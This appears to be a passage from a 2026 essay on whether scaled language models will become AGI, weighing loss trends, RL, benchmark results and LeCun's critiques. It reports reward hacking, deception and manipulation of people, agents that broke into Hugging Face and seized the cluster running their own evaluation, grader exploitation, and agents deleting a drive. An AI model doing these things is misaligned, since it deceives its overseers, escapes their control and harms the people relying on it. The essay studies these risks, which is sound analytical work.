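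The trend he extrapolates is also largely a trend in language models. In the second lecture he reasoned from progress since 2018 and saw "really no evidence" that a slowdown will occur in the next four years, according to BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026). The most obvious way he has been wrong, he told Patel, is that things moved much faster than he anticipated. In 2023 his estimates for very powerful AI were 15% by 2030 and 40% by 2040. (Those may not refer to quite the same event as the 2026 figure, but no plausible difference in definition would account for the whole change.)

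This doesn't show that Christiano has adopted the narrow claim. In his fast scenario, AI systems take over AI research. He wrote in September 2026 that full automation could produce more algorithmic progress in six months than there has been since the transformer, as Raj reports in *OpenAI board member says firm not doing enough, warns of catastrophic risks*. A system built after those nine years' worth of progress might resemble today's language models as little as they resemble the networks of 2016. If that system were the first AGI, the narrow claim would be false, as in the earlier case of a language model that invents its successor, but Christiano's warning would be much the same.

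Christiano's account of the danger has changed less than his timelines. In *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, Christiano (2026) argues that present training methods produce models that pursue high scores and increasingly cheat, lie and manipulate people to get them. Penalising the cheating sometimes teaches them to cheat more cleverly. In the 2016 example, the shareholders depended on keeping control of the hardware and the reward signal. When OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in 2026, they ended up taking over the cluster that ran their own evaluation. Those agents were built on language models, but he had described the same problem for RL agents in general.

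Other alignment researchers had objected to the older picture, arguing that rewards shape how a system thinks and need not become what it wants. Christiano accepted in an online exchange that a system trained by RL might get a lot of reward without trying to. His 2026 claim that the models do want high scores is therefore stronger, and he bases it more on their recent behaviour than on the mathematics of RL. In *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi, 2026) writes that the world Christiano now describes is remarkably close, except for the timing, to the one he might have described in 2016.

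### How the narrower sense changes the reading of evidence

Once "prosaic AGI" means a language model, a weakness of language models looks like a weakness of every known method. The phrase "current paradigms" creates the same confusion. VentureBeat's *Thinking Machines challenges OpenAI's AI scaling strategy* quotes a researcher named Rafailov, who believes that current paradigms will not reach AGI at any scale because the models lack the ability to learn. He explains that developers give a reasoning model a hard mathematics problem, reward it for a solution, and then end the exercise, regardless of what else the model may have discovered. His objection is to what developers reward, not to deep learning as a whole. A neural network trained by gradient descent under a different scheme could avoid this problem, and that network might even be a language model.

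The opposite mistake is to treat every alternative to language models as a departure from known methods. In 2016, an RL agent that plans with a learned model of its surroundings could have counted as prosaic if known ideas were enough to build it. In debates today, it is more likely to appear as a rival to prosaic AGI. Byrnes now expects a paradigm shift to what he calls "brain-like AGI" (Shapira, *How Friendly AI Will Become Deadly*). Whether such a system would be prosaic in Christiano's sense depends on how much about the brain's learning methods remains to be discovered.

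The illustrative probabilities used earlier show how large the difference can be. Suppose that language models need no new idea about intelligence, and that the same is true of networks accounting for 20 of the 35 percentage points given to other gradient-trained networks. Prosaic AGI in the 2016 sense then has a probability of 50% plus 20%, or 70%. The failure considered earlier, which is three times as likely if the first AGI is not a language model, lowers that probability to 55%, whereas it halves the probability of the narrow claim to 25%. Two forecasters could agree on all these figures, yet the one who uses "prosaic AGI" to mean language models would report that it had become half as likely, while the one who uses the 2016 sense would still consider it more likely than not.

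## The argument that scaled language models are enough

People who expect language models to become AGI are mostly extrapolating from what these models have already learned to do. Their argument has four premises:

1. The error that language models make in predicting text keeps falling as developers scale them up.
2. A model that predicts better can also do more kinds of work.
3. RL carries a model's ability beyond the examples that people have written down.
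4. The abilities that models still lack will come from more of the same treatment.

Researchers have measurements that bear on the premises about prediction, general ability and RL. The remaining premise, about the missing abilities, is a forecast, and most of the dispute is about it. Even if all four premises hold, another kind of network could become the first AGI.

### The error in prediction is still falling

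In November 2026 OpenAI published *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by its chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, which contains figures of a kind that closed laboratories had mostly kept private. The figures show how well OpenAI's base models, which have had only pretraining, predict a fixed sample of the company's own code that it keeps out of the training data. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains that the measure, log-perplexity, is the same as the average loss per token. The probabilities in the table are geometric means calculated from OpenAI's values.

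| Model | Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token | Ability that OpenAI associates with this level |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| An unnamed later model | 0.76 | 47% | New results in mathematics |
| Expected next | 0.68–0.70 | about 50% | Unknown |

These values are not comparable with Chinchilla's predicted loss of 1.974, because that figure is for a different dataset, and code is more predictable than most prose.

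Three researchers at METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do, examined the shape of OpenAI's curve in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026). They show a fit in which the loss falls by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. Going from 0.76 to 0.70 would take less than five months at the later rate, compared with nearly three years at the earlier one.

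The steep part of the curve covers less than a year, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reports that Toby Ord suspects it is a measurement artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this, but he notes that OpenAI's sample of held-out code is small and that the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, changed between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If the total loss on a file is 900, the loss per token is 0.90 when the file is split into 1,000 tokens and about 0.95 when a new tokenizer splits it into 950. A switch to longer tokens therefore makes the later model look worse, which might hide some progress around 2024 but would not explain a sharp fall in 2026.

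A bigger problem is that OpenAI plots the loss against time, while the premise is about scale. Raschka would like to see the same plot against training computation. OpenAI attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term research and investment in computing, and less to AI systems that now help with the research. So prediction is still improving, but outsiders cannot tell how much of that came from making the models bigger.

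Better data may have contributed a lot to progress in pretraining. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, collected a published model recipe and a public body of text for each year from 2019 to 2025, trained small models on combinations of them, and compared the results on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Newer data reduced the computing needed for a given score by a factor of 12.0, and newer recipes by a factor of 3.7. Their largest runs used about 1/60,000 as much computing as Chinchilla, and they suspect that data quality matters less for big models. They also note that new designs may have been valuable mainly because they made very large training runs possible.

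If data has mattered this much, the limited supply of human text is a serious objection. Patel and Han see no sign that progress is stalling, but they expect it to stall if synthetic data, which models write, turns out to be a poor substitute for human text. Genewein and colleagues reply that training on a system's own interactions, in simulations and in the real world, may overcome the shortage fairly smoothly. In *An Alternative Trajectory for Generative AI*, Belova, Kansal and colleagues (2026) warn that models trained on another model's text often degrade, and they propose generating examples from sources that a program can verify, such as formal proofs. These positions are closer than they look, because a correct proof is good training material no matter what wrote it, while an unchecked essay may only repeat the model's mistakes. The shortage of text is thus easiest to overcome in subjects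 where a program can check the answers.

### Better prediction usually brings more ability

OpenAI's post defends the second premise by pointing to past models. GPT-2 wrote coherent paragraphs, GPT-3 picked up new tasks from a few examples, and models with a loss below 0.8 have produced major results in cybersecurity and mathematics. There is also a reason to expect small improvements in loss to matter more as a model gets better. Suppose one token in a hundred decides whether an argument works. If a model raises its probability for those tokens from 0.7% to 37%, its average loss falls by only 0.04, but it can now follow arguments that it couldn't before. OpenAI also expects smaller gains to correspond to larger leaps as the loss approaches its unknown floor.

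But OpenAI matched the abilities to the loss values afterwards, and concedes that nobody could have known the abilities in advance. So a curve can predict when the loss will reach 0.70 without showing whether a model with that loss could do a skilled person's job.

A model's usefulness also depends only loosely on the quality of its base model. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI's base models hardly improved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, so nearly all of the company's progress came from later stages of training and from models that reason before they answer. GPT-6.2 Astra has a much better base model than GPT-5.2, but Mowshowitz considers it a step back in many practical uses, despite its greater intelligence.

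The best-known measure of the ability itself is METR's time horizon, described in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR records how long professionals take on more than a hundred tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. For each AI model, it then fits a curve that relates the chance of success to the human time. The 50% horizon is the task length at which the fitted chance of success is 50%. Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives horizons of 4 minutes for GPT-4, 40 minutes for o1, 3 hours for GPT-5 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026. In January, METR (2026) put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days, or a 17-fold increase a year, though in March it corrected a mistake that had affected its measurements.

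The task set now has too few hard tasks to measure the best models. Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest ones, so METR could not determine the upper limit of its ability, and the confidence interval for the model runs from 5 to 66 hours. METR warns that any measurement above 16 hours is unreliable. By November 2026, METR was presenting evidence in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

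Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score to avoid relying on a single task set. Its page *GPT-5 mini* lists a score of 146 for that model, a small OpenAI model from August 2025, and 173 for the best model. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* describes a METR investigation of Anthropic that used the index. The investigation found that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as from March 2024 to October 2025, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. However, the index can only combine existing tests, so if few benchmarks measure lasting memory or judgement on a long project, a model can gain many points without improving at either.

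### How RL on checkable tasks works

RL accounts for much of what OpenAI's loss curve misses. Developers start with a pretrained model and a large collection of problems whose answers a program can check. A mathematics problem may have a known numerical answer, and a piece of code may have to pass a set of tests. The model makes several attempts at each problem, which differ because it picks tokens at random according to their probabilities. The program then gives each attempt a score, usually 1 for success and 0 for failure. In one common version, the training algorithm compares each score with the group's average and moves the parameters in the direction

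$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}(r_i-\bar r)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i\mid x)$$

G is the number of attempts, r_i is the score of attempt y_i, r̄ is the average score, and π is again the probability the model gives to an attempt at problem x. Suppose two of eight attempts succeed. The average is 0.25, so each success gets a weight of 0.75 and each failure gets −0.25. The update makes the tokens in the two successful attempts more likely and those in the other six less likely. It also rewards any useless steps in the successes and penalises good steps in the failures. Over many thousands of problems these errors tend to cancel out, and steps that help, such as checking a result or abandoning a bad approach, become more common.

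RL doesn't require anyone to show the model a solution, so it might take the model beyond human examples. But the model has to succeed sometimes. If all eight attempts in a group fail, each attempt's weight is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. When a model solves a problem once in a thousand attempts, a group of eight contains a success only 0.8% of the time.

RL also yields little information for the compute it uses. Pretraining supplies a correct answer for every token, whereas a pass-or-fail score supplies at most one bit about an attempt that may run to tens of thousands of tokens. If one attempt in a hundred succeeds, the average is only about 0.08 bits. Developers can get more information per attempt by choosing problems that the model solves about half the time, and a better base model solves more of the hard ones. Progress in pretraining therefore reduces the compute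 that RL needs, which is a decent reply to the objection that RL uses too much of it.

Despite this reply, extrapolating recent trends is still a problem. When RL used a small part of the training budget, developers could increase it very quickly. Raising its share from 1% to 50% is a 50-fold increase without a larger budget, but it can happen only once. The later stages of training already use roughly as much computing as pretraining, so most of that increase has probably happened. Further growth in RL has to come from larger budgets or better methods.

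### Whether RL creates ability or brings it out

OpenAI's post describes RL as one of several ways to elicit abilities that a pretrained model already has. Raschka similarly describes the later stages of training as giving a model access to its knowledge. If that is right, RL can't take a model far beyond the abilities it gained in pretraining.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, tested this idea on mathematics, code and visual reasoning. They compared base models with versions of the same models after RL, counting a problem as solved if any of a model's attempts was right. The RL versions solved more problems when given one attempt, but the base models solved more when given many. On the Minerva mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9 percentage points more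 problems than its RL version when each had 128 attempts. Yue and colleagues concluded that RL had made the models better at finding solutions they could already find, but had narrowed the range of problems they could solve at all.

Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025), in *ProRL*, argued that such experiments stopped RL too early and covered too few kinds of problem. Their team at Nvidia trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters for more than 2,000 steps on 136,000 problems, which included logic puzzles and science questions as well as mathematics and code. Accuracy on the first attempt rose by about 15 percentage points in mathematics and 55 on the logic puzzles. The trained model also solved some puzzles that the original model failed however many attempts it had. In mathematics, where the original model was already fairly strong, training often added few or no problems to those the model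 could solve when given many attempts.

The two results are compatible. RL seems to add most where a model starts weak, and in familiar subjects it may mainly make good answers more frequent. Both studies used models far smaller than frontier models, and Liu and colleagues started with one already trained on a larger reasoning model's answers, so neither study is conclusive about the largest training runs.

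For the narrow claim, the distinction may matter less than it seems. Suppose a proof has 100 steps and the model has a 90% chance of getting each one right. Its chance of completing the proof is about 1 in 38,000. If RL raises the reliability of each step to 99%, the chance becomes 37%. The model can now regularly produce proofs that it almost never produced before, including some that no person has written, even though RL has taught it no new kind of step.

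### What the mathematical results of 2026 add

Mathematics provides the best evidence that language models can go beyond human examples. FrontierMath Tier 4 is Epoch AI's hardest set of research-level problems, with answers that a program can check. On the current version, Epoch AI lists GPT-5 mini at 12%, which is about five of only 43 problems, and the best model at 100%, so the benchmark can't measure further progress. Epoch AI had to revise FrontierMath in June 2026 because many of its problems contained errors.

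A more impressive result followed in November 2026, when the mathematician Levent Alpöge, who is affiliated with Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had developed with Claude over about six weeks. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the distribution of prime numbers. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) reports that the proof first appeared as about 17 million lines of Lean code, without a conventional paper. Lean is a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from its axioms and earlier results. A later version of the proof has about 76,000 lines. VentureBeat credits Luke Sernau and collaborators with shortening it, while Mowshowitz credits Anthropic and Claude.

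The day after the release, the organisations that maintain Lean and Mathlib, its main library of mathematics, jointly certified the statement and the proof as correct. Andrew Sutherland of MIT and others also checked the proof independently. Lean can confirm that a proof establishes a formal statement, but it can't check whether that statement means what mathematicians intended. The statement here matches a version that Mathlib had already vetted, which leaves little room for that kind of error. VentureBeat takes much of this record from Wikipedia. Conventional peer review is far behind, and the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for a proof, still lists the problem as open. The proof is very probably correct, but mathematicians have only begun to work out what they can learn from it.

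Another November result had a weaker check. Anthropic and OpenAI separately released Lean proofs that VP and VNP, two classes of algebraic problems, are different. The question is related to the more famous P versus NP problem. According to Anthropic's paper, only AI readers had judged whether its formal statements matched the mathematical claims. Lean checks the steps of a proof but not whether the statements match the claims, so it could have verified a proof of the wrong theorem.

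The Riemann proof and the FrontierMath scores make it very hard to maintain that language models only recombine solutions people have already found. The proof is weaker evidence that they can do all of a mathematician's work, since Alpöge worked with Claude throughout. The physicist Nathaniel Craig supplied the strategy for another result that month, on defining the Standard Model of particle physics on a grid, and GPT-6 Astra then led the detailed proof work. Mowshowitz mentions an OpenAI paper that may go further by building a new theory instead of solving an existing problem, but people dispute what earlier work it should have cited.

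### Whether the remaining gaps will close the same way

Language models may succeed in mathematics because it is easy to check. Belova and colleagues argue that the models reason deeply only in domains like mathematics and coding, where people had already worked out precise concepts and rules. Claims in physics can be harder to check. In a preprint from the same month as the Riemann proof, Venkatesa Chandrasekaran, a physicist who also works at OpenAI, used about 400 million tokens of GPT-6 Astra's work to propose a quantum theory of gravity. Physicists dispute the theory, and no program can determine who is right.

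There is also some evidence that RL helps mainly on tasks similar to those developers train models on. Epoch AI checked four measures of capabilities for an acceleration around the time reasoning models appeared, and found none in the measure based on the WeirdML benchmark. WeirdML gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that recent RL has not focused on such conditions, which may explain the steady trend. Judging prose is even harder to automate, and Mowshowitz finds that AI systems remain remarkably bad at writing, although some of the users he quotes disagree.

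People who hold the narrow claim have two good replies. First, domains that are behind may catch up, because METR has found similar exponential trends in other domains, although a model's horizon can be far shorter in one domain than in another. If horizons double every four months, a domain where the horizon is 30 times shorter is about 20 months behind. Second, developers can replace the checking program with another model that grades answers, much as RLHF uses a network trained on human preferences. But a system trained against a grader can learn to exploit the grader's mistakes, so this method works only as far as somebody can keep the grading accurate.

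Reliability is a separate difficulty, because a model that can do a task may not do it dependably. In *The latest AI scaling graph* (2025), Marcus objected to METR's use of a 50% success rate and to measuring difficulty by human time. METR does not report a 99% horizon because that would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty ones could distort the result. It expects the trend at high reliability to look much like the trends at 50% and 80%. This is plausible but untested, and even if the trend is similar, the horizons could be much shorter. GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks near its horizon and always failed on another third, so retrying would not fix all of its failures there.

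Passing an automatic test is also easier than producing work that people want. A March 2026 study in METR's *Notes* examined code changes that recent AI agents had written for SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software problems. Project maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed the tests. An AGI would also have to match an experienced employee, but METR's horizons are closer to what a new hire could do because its tasks are self-contained.

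These objections make the track record weaker evidence, but it still counts. Benchmarks exist mainly for work that somebody has found a way to score, and the same scoring makes RL possible. The gaps that people have seen close are therefore disproportionately in work that suits RL. A forecaster should expect further rapid progress in mathematics and programming, but should be less confident about management, original research or learning a job over several months. The most direct evidence that scaled language models are enough would be fast progress in work that is hard to score and has had little RL aimed at it.

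### How far current systems have left scaling behind

In the strict sense, scaling means training the same kind of model with more parameters on more text. OpenAI departed from this approach with GPT-5 in 2025. Epoch AI concludes that the company used less computing power to train it than GPT-4.5, and put as much further training as it could into a smaller model. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* attributes such choices to a shortage of computing power and pressure from competitors, and reports that these constraints are now changing. The steep fall in OpenAI's loss curve in 2026 is consistent with a return to pretraining, but not to pretraining alone.

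A current system combines several kinds of progress. According to Raschka, a model gets its knowledge from pretraining, further training gives it access to that knowledge, and the harness, the software that connects the model to tools, lets it apply the knowledge. Extra reasoning before an answer adds ability without lowering the loss. By the earlier definition, most of these are ordinary add-ons, so they are compatible with the middle form of the narrow claim, but they involve much more than making a model like Chinchilla larger.

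Extrapolating the recent trend means assuming that research will keep producing improvements at the same pace. Genewein and colleagues estimate that each year hardware gives 1.5 times as much computing per dollar, spending grows 2.5-fold, and better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given result by a factor of three. Together, these make effective compute grow about 11-fold a year, which they round down to ten. At the unrounded rate, a hundredfold increase takes about 1.9 years, but it would take about 3.5 years if algorithms stopped improving. Genewein and colleagues attribute most of the algorithmic gains to many small changes instead of a few breakthroughs, and the narrow claim requires steady work of that kind.

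## LeCun's arguments against language models

Yann LeCun does not expect steady work on language models to produce human-level AI. He agrees with supporters of the narrow claim on nearly everything else about how machines learn, so his objections are a better test of that claim than those of critics who doubt neural networks altogether. He has a commercial interest, since he is developing an alternative at AMI Labs, a company with over $1 billion from investors. The laboratories that defend language models have far more money at stake.

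### What he accepts and what he rejects

LeCun described his design for an intelligent machine in a 2022 position paper. According to a summary from that August, *[LeCun] A path towards autonomous machine intelligence* (2022), every module in it is differentiable, so gradient descent can calculate slopes through it, and many of the modules learn. LeCun asks in the paper how machines can reason and plan in ways that fit gradient-based learning, and how they can learn about the world largely by observing it, which is a question about self-supervised learning. If a machine of this design became the first AGI, the broad claim would be true.

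LeCun rejects language models as the core of a general AI system. For video and other sensor data, he also rejects generative training, in which a network learns to produce the missing or future data itself. His alternative, JEPA, predicts an abstract representation of that data.

His statements about language models vary in strength. In February 2025 he advised researchers not to work on them, and that May he denied that scaling alone would be enough, as Language Log's *AMI not AGI?* records. He made a stronger claim at Davos in January 2026, arguing that language models will never achieve humanlike intelligence, according to Kahn (2026) in *AI luminaries at Davos clash over how close human-level intelligence really is*. But at a Paris conference in June, according to Observer, he said that building better language models could be one path, though "kind of a slow way". The narrow claim would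 be false on either view, since the January statement makes language models a dead end and the June one, though it suggests only that they are slower, implies that something else will get there first.

LeCun also concedes that language models are useful. In Hindustan Times' *Human race years away from artificial general intelligence*, he lists code, mathematics and law as areas where they are strong because language supports the reasoning. The News International's *Yann LeCun’s ‘world model’ AI vision challenges LLM road to superintelligence* quotes him as expecting them to become useful wherever generating code can help, which he calls "a lot of applications". 鉅亨網's *圖靈獎得主楊立昆給出AI模型的下一步！重砲批判LLM*, a Chinese-language summary of a 2026 interview, reports that he uses them himself and would keep them as one layer of a three-layer system. The language model would handle conversation and recall,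 and work directly on code, mathematics and documents. A world model would predict consequences and plan, and a decision layer would hold the goals and safety limits. The world model would probably be the core of that system, although a programmer using it might get most of the benefit from the language model.

In Seoul in October 2026, LeCun said that language models succeed at coding and mathematics because the sequences in those fields are predictable, according to The Korea Times' *AI pioneer sees Korea's role in developing world model* (2026). The Riemann proof, released the next month, makes this explanation look weak, since mathematicians had failed to find its steps for 167 years. The models more likely succeed because work in those fields is easy to check, and plenty of other work is hard to predict but fairly easy to check.

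### Compounding error

Financial Express' *Why AI Godfather, Yann LeCun, is making a billion-dollar gamble* gives the argument in a sentence: language models predict text one token at a time, so their errors accumulate exponentially. Suppose that each step has a probability e of containing an error that ruins the answer, that the errors are independent, and that nothing repairs them. The probability that all n steps succeed is then

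$$P(\text{success}) = (1-e)^n$$

If e is 0.001, an answer of 1,000 steps succeeds about 37% of the time, and an answer of 10,000 steps succeeds about once in 22,000 attempts. A long proof or a month of programming would almost certainly fail.

The best reply is that models can correct their errors. If a model corrects 99% of them, the effective error rate per step falls from 0.001 to 0.00001, and the chance of success over 10,000 steps rises to about 90%. The table shows results for other lengths and correction rates.

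| Steps | No errors corrected | 90% corrected | 99% corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 37% | 90% | 99% |
| 10,000 | 0.005% | 37% | 90% |
| 100,000 | Practically 0 | 0.005% | 37% |

Correcting errors delays the decline in a model's success rate but doesn't prevent it. A model that catches 99% of its errors can work 100 times longer at the same success rate, but to work ten times longer than that, it must catch 99.9%. Whether language models can do long tasks therefore depends on how their ability to find mistakes improves, which can't be determined from the formula.

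The assumption that errors are independent is also doubtful, because they tend to cluster in tasks that a model finds hard. Suppose that a model never errs on half of its tasks and has an error rate of 0.002 per step on the other half. Its average error rate is still 0.001, but it succeeds on about 50% of tasks with 10,000 steps, whereas the simple formula gives 0.005%. GPT-5's record on METR's tasks looks a little like this, since near its horizon it always succeeded on some tasks and always failed on others. Such a model struggles with particular kinds of work rather than steadily accumulating errors across all tasks.

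Clustered errors can also make it harder for a model to check its own work. A model that has misread a question will probably approve an answer that fits its misreading. If 5% of its errors come from such misreadings and it catches all the rest, its chance of success at 10,000 steps is about 61%, no matter how often it rereads the answer. A check that doesn't depend on the model's reading of the question, such as running the code or asking a colleague, can catch some of the remaining errors.

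The Riemann proof shows how much an outside check can do. International Business Times' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis* reports that the first version had about 175,000 files and 239 million bytes, or roughly 80 million tokens at three bytes each. At an error rate of 0.001 per token, all but about one in 115,000 errors would have to be caught for a text that long to have an even chance of being flawless. The proof checker Lean made this possible by rejecting every faulty step. So errors do not have to compound when a model works with a strict checker and a mathematician who steers it. The proof is much weaker evidence about a model that works alone for months on something no program can check.

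Some errors also can't be undone. 鉅亨網 reports LeCun's example of coding agents that deleted a hard drive by mistake. A model can correct a bad line in a proof, but it can't restore a deleted disk without a backup or undo the damage when a robot drops a glass.

Compounding error is probably LeCun's weakest argument against language models in particular, because it applies to anything that works in steps. People make errors too, and a world model that predicts a long series of future states will drift from what happens. The usual remedy is to look at the actual result and plan again. His proposed systems could do that, and so can a language model with access to the result.

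### How much data a child takes in

LeCun also argues that text contains too little data. IT之家's *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练 AI 永远无法达到人类水平智能*, a Chinese news report, gives his figures. Nearly all the public text on the internet comes to 20–30 trillion tokens, at about three bytes each. A child is awake for about 16,000 hours in the first four years, and the optic nerves carry about 2 megabytes a second to the brain. At the upper figure for text, the two totals are

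$$3\times10^{13}\ \text{tokens} \times 3\ \text{bytes} = 9\times10^{13}\ \text{bytes}$$

$$16{,}000\ \text{h} \times 3{,}600\ \text{s/h} \times 2\times10^{6}\ \text{bytes/s} \approx 1.15\times10^{14}\ \text{bytes}$$

Both are close to 10¹⁴ bytes, or 100 terabytes. LeCun concludes that training on text alone can never produce human-level AI. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports that he made the same comparison in Paris in July.

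LeCun's arithmetic is right, but his conclusion doesn't follow from it. If the totals are equal, a language model has received about as much raw data as a four-year-old, yet it can prove theorems and the child can't. LeCun needs the further premise that a child's data teaches something that text leaves out, which may well be true but can't be inferred from the number of bytes.

Bytes are a poor measure of useful information. By this calculation, a child who stares at a blank wall for an hour takes in 7.2 gigabytes, the same as a child who watches someone cook for an hour. Text is much more condensed. A person reading 250 words a minute, day and night, would need about 150,000 years to read 20 trillion words.

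Comparing compressed sizes is fairer. A model with Chinchilla's predicted loss of 1.974 could in principle store text at about 2.8 bits per token instead of 24, which would reduce the 90 terabytes to about 11. That loss is specific to one dataset, so the figure is rough. The visual data would probably shrink by much more, because most of what the eye sees at one moment was there the moment before. LeCun thinks much of what remains is unpredictable detail that a learner should ignore. If he is right, those bytes hardly count as knowledge a language model lacks. People blind from birth also reach ordinary adult intelligence without this visual data, although they learn a great deal from hearing, touch and movement.

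LeCun's remarks about cars weaken the argument further. NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026) reports that in November 2026 he told Elon Musk, whose company Tesla makes cars, that Musk had "billions of hours of training data" and still no fully autonomous driving. One billion hours is more than 60,000 times the number of hours a child has been awake by the age of four. If that much data has not produced a driver as adaptable as a teenager, the problem must be the learning method rather than the amount of data.

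The argument from data volume counts, at most, against models trained only on text. The narrow claim also allows training on images, sound and video, and LeCun notes that people upload 10¹⁴ bytes of video to YouTube about every half hour. Developers could easily make up the difference in bytes if language models can learn efficiently from video, but LeCun denies that they can.

### Continuous and noisy input

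LeCun argues that generative methods work for language because it is discrete, and fail for "continuous, noisy data" (quoted in Hindustan Times). A language model has a finite list of tokens, so it can give substantial probability to several different continuations. For video, such a list would be too long to use. Even a colour image of 100 by 100 pixels contains 30,000 numbers, and if each can take 256 values, there are about 10 to the power of 72,000 possible images.

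His example, as 鉅亨網 retells it, is an open bottle full of water. Someone who pushes it knows that it may fall over, but not in which direction, and certainly not how the light will play on it. Suppose that a network has to predict a single picture of the result, and that the bottle falls to the left or to the right with equal probability. Take one pixel on the left that will have the value 1 if the bottle lands there and 0 if it doesn't. If the network predicts p, its expected squared error is

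$$\tfrac{1}{2}(1-p)^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}p^2$$

The error is smallest at p = 0.5, where it is 0.25, compared with 0.5 for a guess of 0 or 1. The network therefore learns to draw two half-transparent bottles, one on each side, an outcome that will never happen.

Networks that predict a single average picture have this problem, but generative methods can avoid it. Engineers can train a separate network to compress small patches of an image into codes from a finite list. A next-token predictor can then give half of the probability to codes for a bottle on the left and half to codes for one on the right. A program picks one of these codes at random, and the predictor bases the later codes on that choice, so the picture shows one solid bottle. Diffusion models, which turn random noise into a picture over many small steps, also produce one definite picture each time they run. LeCun's statement that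 generative methods fail on continuous data is therefore too strong.

A multimodal language model does not have to predict images to use them. An encoder network can turn a picture into lists of numbers, and the language model then predicts only the text of the answer. Meta's V-JEPA 2, a 2025 video model that follows LeCun's approach, was trained without generating pixels. Its developers used it as the encoder for a language model, and the combination scored 84.0 on PerceptionTest, a set of questions about videos, according to the abstract that Language Log reproduces. This supports LeCun's view of how to train on video, but it also shows that a language model can use the result.

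The remaining part of the argument is that generative training on video is wasteful. Suppose that the direction in which a bottle falls accounts for one bit of the information in a clip, and that ripples and reflections account for a million. A generative loss counts every bit equally, so almost all of the network's training goes toward predicting the ripples and reflections. Text has much less of this problem because the writer has already left out most of the detail. The sentence "the bottle fell to the left" describes almost nothing but the outcome. Developers can reduce the waste by compressing video before the network predicts it, though good compression depends on knowing which details matter. The argument makes it plausible that a next-token predictor will learn inefficiently from video, which supports LeCun's phrase about a slow way better than his word "never".

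### Predicting the results of actions

LeCun's most important argument is about planning. In a lecture that Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026) describes, he defined a world model in effect as a function from the current state and an imagined action to the next state:

$$s_{t+1} = f(s_t, a_t)$$

Here s is the state, a is the action and f is the learned model. A planner can apply f repeatedly to compare several courses of action before it takes any of them. LeCun told the audience that almost none of today's agents can predict the outcome of their actions, and Kahn reports that LeCun can't imagine building agents without this ability.

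According to 鉅亨網, LeCun thinks that language models lack the ability to imagine the consequences of actions. Before crossing a road, a person imagines whether a car will come and whether it would be safer to wait. A language model can write a sentence about what might happen, but LeCun thinks it only reproduces patterns from its training text. When it reasons step by step, it finds the plan that sounds best, which may not be the one that would work best. For example, when asked whether to walk to a car wash 100 metres away, many models recommend walking because the distance is short, although the car has to get there too.

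It is hard to deny that acting well usually requires prediction, but the premise that next-token prediction can't provide it is more doubtful. Training data includes many records of computer sessions in which a command is followed by its output. To predict the output, a network has to estimate what the command will do, given everything that happened before. This prediction has the same form as LeCun's f, with text in place of physical states. Experiments are needed to determine how well it works, and whether the network has an internal model of the situation or a large collection of shortcuts.

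A program can supply the search as well. It can ask a language model for ten plans, have the model predict the result of each, and keep the best. LeCun regards tools and similar additions as external patches that do not change how the model learns. He is right, but the narrow claim allows ordinary add-ons, so his objection succeeds only if the model's predictions are too poor for the search to help.

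The success of coding agents is weaker evidence on this point than it may seem, because an agent can often try something instead of predicting what will happen. Within seconds, it can run a program, read the error message and restore the previous version. People can't use this kind of trial and error to choose a medical treatment or cross a busy road. The relevant test is how well language models plan when a trial is expensive or irreversible. A few questions like the one about the car wash do not settle this either. One user who replied to LeCun compared his post to mocking ChatGPT in 2024 because it couldn't count the Rs in "strawberry".

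Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, agrees with part of LeCun's criticism. Kahn reports that Hassabis lists planning and reasoning among the gaps in current systems, along with long-term memory, continual learning and learning from a few examples. But Hassabis thinks AGI may need only "one or two more breakthroughs", whereas LeCun calls for a completely different approach. So someone can accept that language models plan badly and still expect one of them, with a major improvement, to be the core of the first AGI.

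### Animal competence and AGI

Much of LeCun's evidence about planning comes from the physical world. When Musk greeted the Riemann proof as a sign that superintelligence had arrived, LeCun replied that most 17-year-olds learn to drive in 20 hours, yet there was still no "level-5" car, meaning one that can drive itself anywhere and in any conditions a person could manage. He added that no robot comes close to what an 8-year-old can do without training.

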